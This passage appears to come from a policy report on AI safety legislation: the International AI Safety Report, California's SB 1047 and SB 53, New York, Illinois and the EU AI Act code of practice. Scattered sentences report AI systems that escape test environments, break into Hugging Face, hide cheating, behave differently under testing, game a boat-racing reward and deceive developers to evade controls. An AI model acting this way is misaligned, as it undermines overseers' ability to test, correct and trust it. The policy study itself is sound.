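Each participating country and organisation nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers and has the final say over the report's scope and wording. The rules giving him these powers date from the first report and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A government can therefore object to a sentence but can't delete it. This protects the report from government edits, but it also makes the report depend heavily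 on one man's judgement.

The nominees are a mixed group, and many are officials rather than AI researchers. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, in July 2025 China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a senior executive at Sony and the United States' was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Ireland's nominee said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had acted as a link to the country's AI experts. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home, so the panel is partly a way to distribute them.

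The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a writing team of more than 30 and a panel from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The writers include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear such a catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's frequent co-author.

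### How the report handles disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the chair and secretariat must seek consensus among the panel. If they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a nearly final draft, and anyone who still disagrees can have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix. Disagreement among specialists in general goes into the main text.

The hardest test of this approach is the passage on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. They break the dispute into three questions: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use that ability harmfully, and whether people will deploy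 them in settings that give them the opportunity to do so.

A legislator can use this because tests of capability bear on the first part, alignment research on the second, and limits on deployment on the third. Two people who disagree about extinction might therefore still agree on one of the measures. The passage cites work on each side but includes no estimate of how many specialists hold each view, so a reader can't tell from it whether the sceptics are a small minority or half the field.

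### Company reviewers

AI companies comment on the report but do not write or approve it. Eighteen businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2026 draft. So did about 30 organisations listed as civil society, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

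Commenting lets companies correct errors about their own models without giving them a vote. Readers can see who commented but not what they asked for or what changed as a result. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments and the replies to them. If this report did the same, a legislator could check whether a company had persuaded the writers to drop an unfavourable sentence. The report marks with an asterisk any source published by an AI company or written largely by company staff. This small measure helps a committee's staff see which claims to check with someone else.

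### Keeping up with the models

The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so it was about two months out of date when it appeared. A full edition comes out roughly once a year. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders explained that this was too slow because reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had gone from novel to routine within months of the first edition. They therefore began to publish shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and the risks they raise, and the second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards.

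The updates shorten the delay, but new events can still make an edition out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. On 23 September, after the summer's escapes from test environments, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The two statements are compatible, because people regained control after those incidents. But a legislator who had read only the February edition would have had an outdated view of AI agents' behaviour.

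### Where legislators have used it

The report has reached legislators, mostly as background. In January 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent the first edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). A House of Lords Library briefing quotes it on early signs that AI systems can undermine oversight. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords about the second edition on the day it came out, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. As an Oxford engineering professor, he would already have known that AI has risks, but the report gave him a source that other peers could look up and that no company or campaign group had written.

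The closest link to a statute is in California. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill, quoted the first edition to explain why legislating under uncertainty is hard. The quotation described what Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma": measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. This supports having some law but doesn't help legislators choose a clause, since supporters and opponents could each quote half of it.

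In the terms used in studies of how legislatures use research, these uses are mainly conceptual or tactical. None can be traced from a recommendation to a numbered section of an act, as the steering committee's work can. The report was not intended to produce that kind of result, so calling this a failure would be unfair.

### Objections to its emphasis and its chair

A report that recommends nothing can still influence policy through its choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced models. Deborah Raji's complaint about the Horizon fellowships, that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harms people already suffer, has some merit here too. Bengio replies that the analysis is most valuable where the least is known, and that a separate UN scientific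 panel covers the wider effects. That panel's preliminary report of July 2026 does cover human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so anyone who already distrusts his judgement will probably distrust it there too.

Bengio chairs a policy-neutral report, but he is also an open advocate. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls frontier AI an "unprecedented threat" and says that companies have no convincing technical solutions. His openness means he is not one of Pielke's stealth advocates, but a sceptical senator could still reasonably ask how someone with such firm views decides what counts as balanced. The best available answer is that the people who worked with him included Kapoor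 and Narayanan, who would have had every reason to object in public if the text had misrepresented their side. Adding a second chair with different views would address the concern better.

The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, despite the report's neutrality. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to sign. Their reasons are unclear and may have had little to do with the text, since the administration had also left the Paris climate agreement in January. The loss of US support still matters because most of the leading AI developers are American, and a member of Congress who cites the report can no longer say that the US government supports it.

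### Who writes the clause

Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A senator who accepts this and wants to make testing compulsory still has to decide which models the bill covers, who runs the tests, how much access the testers get and what happens after a bad result. The report's neutrality keeps the panel credible but leaves these decisions to others, which gives an advantage to anyone who brings a draft. A developer's lobbyist, for example, can accept the finding in full, argue that it makes compulsory tests premature, and offer a milder clause that is ready to use.

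A commission like Schmidt's would fill the gap, but with more serious conflicts of interest than it had in defence. Congress and the companies both wanted more AI in defence, so the commissioners' interests mostly matched their instructions. A law on frontier AI would restrict some of the same companies, and executives on a drafting commission would help decide which of their own models needed testing and who could see the results.

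Some arrangements fall between these two. California asked a group of academics for policy principles but not bill text, and the European Union gives its scientific panel a role in enforcing an existing law. Congress could also split the work. An evidence panel would publish its findings, and committee staff and the chamber's own drafters would write the clause. The panel would then state publicly only whether the clause covers the models and behaviour its sponsor intends, and would attach any dissents.

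## California: a vetoed AI safety bill, an expert report and a law

California has tried both ways of using experts on AI safety within two years. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. An AI safety group had helped to draft the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics, who wrote no bill text. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that was also by Wiener. Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so either bill would affect much of the industry.

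### What SB 1047 required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both chambers passed in late August 2024 covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, add a way to shut it down and write a safety plan that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included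 similar damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a human would have been a serious crime. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

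The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of prescribing a particular safety test. A court could have compared a developer's safety plan with those of other developers that had similarly powerful models. The standard could therefore have risen as alignment research improved, but the industry's own habits would have helped to set it.

SB 1047 would have given AI safety specialists a permanent role in state government. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the bill's computing thresholds. The board would have had to include specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, two academics, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

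### Who supplied the text and how it changed

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and outside organisations that propose it or help to write it can be its official sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive campaign group. Congress has no equivalent label, but California's legislative committees name a bill's sponsors in their analyses, so anyone can look them up.

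Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, gives the fullest account of who contributed what, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's backers. It credits Economic Security California Action with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. It assumes that the Center for AI Safety supplied the technical expertise but doesn't say which clauses the Center wrote. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site hostile to the bill, reported that the Center had set up its lobbying arm partly because Wiener contacted it. Wiener had already become interested in AI risk through discussion evenings in San Francisco. This looks like the legislative subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, except that the legislator sought the help.

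The bill's safety standard changed a great deal. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the first version let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it reasonably believed that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modifications. The absence of a capability is very hard to establish, because testers who don't find it may just not have tried hard enough. The final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks.

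Anthropic had objected to the bill in July, and Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August. He dropped a proposed state division for frontier models, leaving the board inside an existing agency. He also limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

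That division makes it hard to believe some opponents' claim that the bill was a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. But Anthropic's comments did weaken enforcement against companies like itself. Wiener could defend the changes as necessary to pass the bill, and the public could at least read what the company had asked for.

### Researchers on both sides

Computer scientists were as divided in Sacramento as they had been in Washington. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell urged the state to adopt the bill. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition, opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Li and the investor Marc Andreessen thought the bill could stifle innovation.

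Li argued in an article that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, where developers let anyone download and modify their models. Astral Codex Ten calls this false, and the bill's final text supports the blog, because the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Meta would not have had to switch off a model on someone else's computer. But Li's broader worry had some basis, because developers would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. That is difficult once strangers can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

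The bill's definition of a modified copy also seems to contain a mistake. It included copies that someone had retrained using no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out cheaper retraining, which is the easiest way to remove safeguards. The drafters presumably meant the opposite. Both chambers passed the bill with this technical error in a central definition, after months of public argument among some of the world's best-known AI researchers.

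Representative Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill, cited Li as California's top AI academic, and supporters could cite Hinton and Bengio in response. Both sides were using what Cash and colleagues call credibility by proxy, and neither gained an advantage from it.

### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company that had launched three days earlier. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and Gray Swan's products seemed likely to supply the kind of data auditors would need. Hendrycks was therefore promoting a bill that might create customers for his company.

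Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never be an auditing company. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million, and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

The company's denial was only a partial answer, because the bill also required testing and safeguards, and a firm selling those could profit without auditing anyone. Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares was much more convincing, because the audit requirement was still in the bill when it passed a month later, and he no longer had shares that could gain from it. He had other ties, including his role as safety adviser to xAI, which Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) had reported in June, but SB 1047 would have restricted xAI. The Center had also received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation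 behind the Horizon fellowships. As with Horizon, this funding is better evidence of a policy aim than of a profit motive.

Li had a comparable interest on the other side. She had founded an AI start-up, by then worth over a billion dollars, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned most aggressively against the bill. Astral Codex Ten complains that neither her article nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this. Neither person's financial interest shows whether SB 1047 was a good bill. But Hendrycks had to choose between his shares and his credibility, while Li was still running her company when Newsom asked her to advise the state.

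### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in a message to the Senate on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

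Astral Codex Ten found the first objection absurd, because opponents had mostly feared that the bill would burden small developers. It claimed that nobody wanted the bill to cover more of them. That claim turned out to be wrong, at least on paper, when the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained in 2025 that SB 53 spared small developers whose models might be dangerous. Their members did have reasons to prefer a rule that also bound their smaller rivals, or no rule at all.

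The blog suggests that Newsom vetoed the bill to return a favor to wealthy technology investors, particularly Ron Conway, a donor who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. That is possible, since Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, but the evidence is circumstantial and comes from the losing side. Newsom's demand for better evidence may have been a convenient reason to refuse, but it still committed him to seeking that evidence.

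### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts including Li would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The legislature had no say in these appointments. Li had opposed SB 1047, so choosing her made the group look less neutral to the bill's supporters, but it also meant companies would find the group's recommendations harder to dismiss as the work of AI pessimists.

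The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through a form with five questions. More than 60 people and organisations replied. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Some respondents published theirs, including the AI Alliance, an industry-backed group, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The working group summarised the objections without naming who had made them, so outsiders can't trace most of its changes to a particular company or critic. The International AI Safety Report, which the group drew on for its account of the risks, has the same weakness.

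Its final report, on 17 June, rested on the principle "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so policymakers should use that knowledge but have it independently checked. The group based this partly on the history of tobacco companies, which concealed their research on smoking and cancer, and oil companies, which played down the warming that their own scientists predicted. Some commenters thought these comparisons unfair, since AI companies publish safety policies and test results voluntarily. The group agreed that the motives might differ but kept the examples. The examples support the case for outside checks even if today's developers are honest, because a company can stop publishing when the results become embarrassing.

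The report recommended more public information about how developers test models and manage risks, and legal protection for independent researchers who look for flaws, since companies might otherwise ban or sue them. It also favoured protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised starting the system with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm officials.

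The report's most technical advice concerned which models a law should cover. A good threshold is one that developers can calculate early, people can measure consistently and outsiders can verify, but these aims conflict. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but can't know how a model will do on a test for dangerous abilities until the model exists, so a law that uses test results as its threshold can't easily impose duties on training. Computing power, though, is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it. The group concluded that computing power works best as a first filter, with other measures used to decide which models deserve closer attention. It also warned against basing the threshold on company size, since a small developer can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek had.

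The group did not say whether SB 1047 should have become law, and it did not draft a replacement. Wiener and his sponsors had to turn the group's principles into legislative text.

### From report to law

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report appeared, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its early text kept two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and passed the Senate 37 to 0. In July, after the final report, Wiener added the main duties on developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three sponsors, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, an AI safety policy group called the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

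The following comparison uses SB 1047 as passed, the working group's final recommendations and SB 53 as signed.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, which regulators could change from 2027 | Useful as a first filter, but not alone | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Money | Training cost over $100 million | Advised against thresholds based on company size | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
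| Safety framework | Developer must publish one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | More public information on risks, safeguards and tests | Large developer must publish one and follow it, but largely chooses its content |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No specific proposal | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public can also report |
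| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors and risks that break no law | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | None, though large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | No scheme of penalties | Up to $1 million per violation |

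For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. The gap would be larger for more expensive models.

Most of SB 53's main ideas were already in SB 1047, so the working group did not originate them, but it did add some details. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the requirement for a separate transparency report on each new model came from the group's recommendations, as did the combination of compulsory and voluntary incident reporting. The group also helped to make disclosure acceptable as a policy in its own right. SB 1047 had used published plans to support a legal duty to prevent harm, whereas SB 53 requires the plans and leaves out most of the duty.

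One provision draws unusually directly on alignment expertise. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The working group had described growing evidence that models could behave this way. The committee's analysis gave legislators further examples, including an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race.

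SB 53 treats other failures of control more narrowly, counting a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so the duty to report would have depended on whether the agent had used deception and how much catastrophic risk the episode revealed. SB 1047 would probably have covered the episode more clearly, because its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely.

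### The last week

The legislature narrowed SB 53 further on 5 September, eight days before the final vote. To meet opponents' concerns, it removed independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030, and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would now give the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

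Removing the audits went against the working group's emphasis on independent checks, as the committee's analysis acknowledged. This weakened the "verify" part of "trust but verify", because a published framework shows state officials what a developer promised, but they often can't tell whether it kept the promise. Excluding contractors also made verification harder, since outside testers are among the people most likely to notice a problem.

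The law also omits SB 1047's expert board. It replaces the attorney general's power to adjust which developers are covered with a requirement that the Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. This keeps the decision with the legislature, but changing an outdated definition will require another bill.

The working group spent about nine months on its report but had no formal role in judging these changes. The committee noted that some campaign groups might not have had time to revise their positions. Its staff explained the amendments and compared them with the report. This analysis was probably the only independent technical guidance that many members received. Experts who deliver principles in June can do little to stop a September deal from departing from them unless someone asks whether the new text still does what they recommended.

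Both sides were using the report by then. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it followed the "trust but verify" approach and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the report's warning about company size to attack the revenue threshold. They had read the report correctly on that point but did not mention its support for independent evaluation.

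### Whether the report caused the law

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", a phrase very close to the expert group's wording. Together with the timing of the July amendments, this is good evidence that the report influenced the bill and gave Newsom language for defending it, though it doesn't show that he would have vetoed the bill without the report.

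The report seems to have done little to win over legislators, who had passed the much stronger SB 1047 before the working group existed. The Senate gave final approval to SB 1047 by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, and to SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor did change his decision, but the second bill was much weaker.

The idea of a narrower bill did not depend on the expert panel either. Soon after the veto, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, suggested that the bill's supporters break it up and deal with transparency, whistleblowers and audits separately. SB 53 roughly followed his advice on transparency and whistleblowers.

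Company opposition had also softened. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047. In 2025 it took the milder position that it would oppose SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill and noted that it and other leading developers already published similar frameworks. Companies can more easily accept a law that mostly requires them to continue what they already do. The report may have helped by making disclosure look like a reasonable compromise, but removing audits and most liability would have reduced opposition anyway.

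Politics outside California had changed as well. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. By September 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and Congress had rejected a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Newsom was now citing the lack of a federal framework as a reason for California to act. There was also more evidence about dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons.

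The report probably made Newsom more likely to sign the later bill, because he had asked for evidence and received it from people he had chosen. Rejecting a modest bill that used their advice would have been awkward. But the same report probably would not have persuaded him to sign SB 1047. Although the panel made regulation easier to defend, it was negotiation that reduced the bill's burdens enough for it to pass.

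### New York and Illinois

New York gives a rough comparison because its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without an expert panel of its own. That version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is the same as in SB 1047, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

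New York's legislators agreed on frontier AI rules without first appointing a panel. But Hochul had California's finished law to copy, so New York's example doesn't show that California's panel was unnecessary.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and also takes effect in 2027. Besides safety frameworks, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California had removed in the last week of negotiations. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says this is the first state law to require such audits. Developers will need to find auditors who understand alignment tests well enough to challenge them, and who don't depend on the same few companies for the rest of their work.

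## The European Union: independent experts write the detail of the AI Act

California's experts gave their advice before the legislature settled the final wording of SB 53. In the European Union, legislators adopted the AI Act first, in 2024, and independent experts then wrote down how developers could comply with its rules for general-purpose models.

Under the Act, every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But it does not specify which tests a developer should run. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says this is deliberate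 because the law is meant to set the results and leave the technical solutions to standards and codes.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it meets the systemic-risk duties, at least until a European standard exists. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. *Article 56* let the Commission write common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which gave companies a good reason to help with the code.

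### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

On 30 July 2024, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, invited people to take part. The call for participants (European Commission, 2024) allowed nine months for the work. Independent experts could apply to lead it, and on 30 September the AI Office announced the 13 chairs and vice-chairs it had chosen.

The 13 ran four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how developers should identify, reduce and manage systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, while also leading the International AI Safety Report. Researchers like him wrote the text themselves, whereas in Congress they had mostly commented on other people's proposals.

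About 1,000 participants joined, including developers, small firms, academics, AI safety specialists, copyright holders and campaign groups. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission had said that participants could comment on each draft at a meeting, or in writing within two weeks, and that the chairs would combine the responses. A two-week deadline favours organisations with full-time policy staff, because a university researcher with other work might not finish reading the draft in time.

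Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that this was because the code was addressed mainly to them. The AI Office promised to share minutes with all participants.

The chairs delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May and only 23 days before developers' duties took effect. The code still took less than ten months from the chairs' appointment, while the Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. Ten of the code's twelve commitments concern safety and security. These ten apply only to developers of the most advanced models, who must assess risks such as losing control of a model.

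### Outside testing, from the first draft to the last

One of the most disputed requirements was that someone other than the developer test a model. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft, which would have developers ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The word "sufficient" left most decisions about this testing open.

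The second draft gave more detail on what evaluators would need, including time, engineering help, computing power and largely unrestricted access to the model. Industry lobbyists objected that this went far beyond normal practice. They wanted the code to allow other methods, such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

The third draft still required outside assessment before release, with exceptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft was much weaker overall than the first, because it covered fewer risks and seemed to protect whistleblowers less. But the institute welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology trade bodies called the assessment requirement burdensome.

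Industry lobbyists then asked for the code to make outside assessment before release optional, and to encourage it only if a model posed new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them and a qualified assessor was available. The European think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

The final code makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is about as safe as an existing model with acceptable risks, or safer. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 working days, which is the four weeks that interface wanted. The exception for similar models resembles one of the industry's conditions, but companies did not get an exemption for having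 enough expertise in-house. These similarities don't prove that either side's request caused the wording, since the third draft already had exceptions and many other people commented on it.

The exception for similar models could be large. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so they usually have a recent one for comparison. They also make the first judgement about whether the two models are similar enough.

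### The charge of privileged access

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl accused technology companies of weakening the code. According to Euronews (2025), they interviewed insiders, analysed lobbying papers and concluded that companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, including more access than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

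Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific complaint at the end of June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access just as the process was ending. This was more serious because most participants had been unable to see what was changing or respond to it for more than three months. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) took comments until 30 March, and no further public draft followed.

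In June, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also planned a formal complaint to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the complaint concerned alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting.

The Commission defended the separate workshops from the start, saying that developers would have to apply the code. This is a fair reason, because the chairs needed to know whether engineers could carry out a proposed test. But it doesn't explain why independent evaluators should not have been there to challenge the companies' answers. The chairs described themselves as independent in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and said they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". Sharing the minutes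 helped other participants, but not the general public.

Some lobbyists saw the opposite bias. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper, complained that "members of civil society" led the working groups and that the code risked creating unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules.

Companies clearly had extra access, since the Commission announced the workshops. It is less clear how much this changed the code. Whistleblower protection and the range of risks shrank between the first and third drafts, but the rule on outside testing became harder to avoid between the second and third. These changes are not enough to show capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense.

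### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of overreach, and that no Chinese company had signed. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed slightly fewer companies, with 21 full signatories and xAI.

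Companies that signed the code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration said this amounted to forcing American companies to sign. Meta and the Chinese developers, which did not sign, must still obey the Act, but the AI Office has to assess whatever evidence of compliance each of them offers instead.

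The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Developers will have questions about the code, such as how similar two models must be before one can skip outside testing. If the taskforce settles such questions, its members will in effect help write the code's details after publication. Campaign groups sit with businesses on a separate Advisory Forum.

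### A panel that can warn the regulator

The Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members. The Commission selects them through an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have one to three members if it has qualified applicants. Citizens of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

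A full panel therefore has at most 12 places for everyone else, including the Americans and Britons who do much of the world's alignment research. The first panel has 11 such members. Applications opened in June 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began. At least four members, including Bengio, led work on the code. They know the text well, but they now also advise on how well their own work performs.

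During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rule does not exclude former employees of developers, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI. Nor does it expressly cover a member whose organisation does business with a developer. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. A stricter rule would exclude many of the few outsiders who have examined unreleased models. It seems better to keep these members and assign someone else when a task concerns a company they have worked with. The Commission must already consider such conflicts when it assigns tasks.

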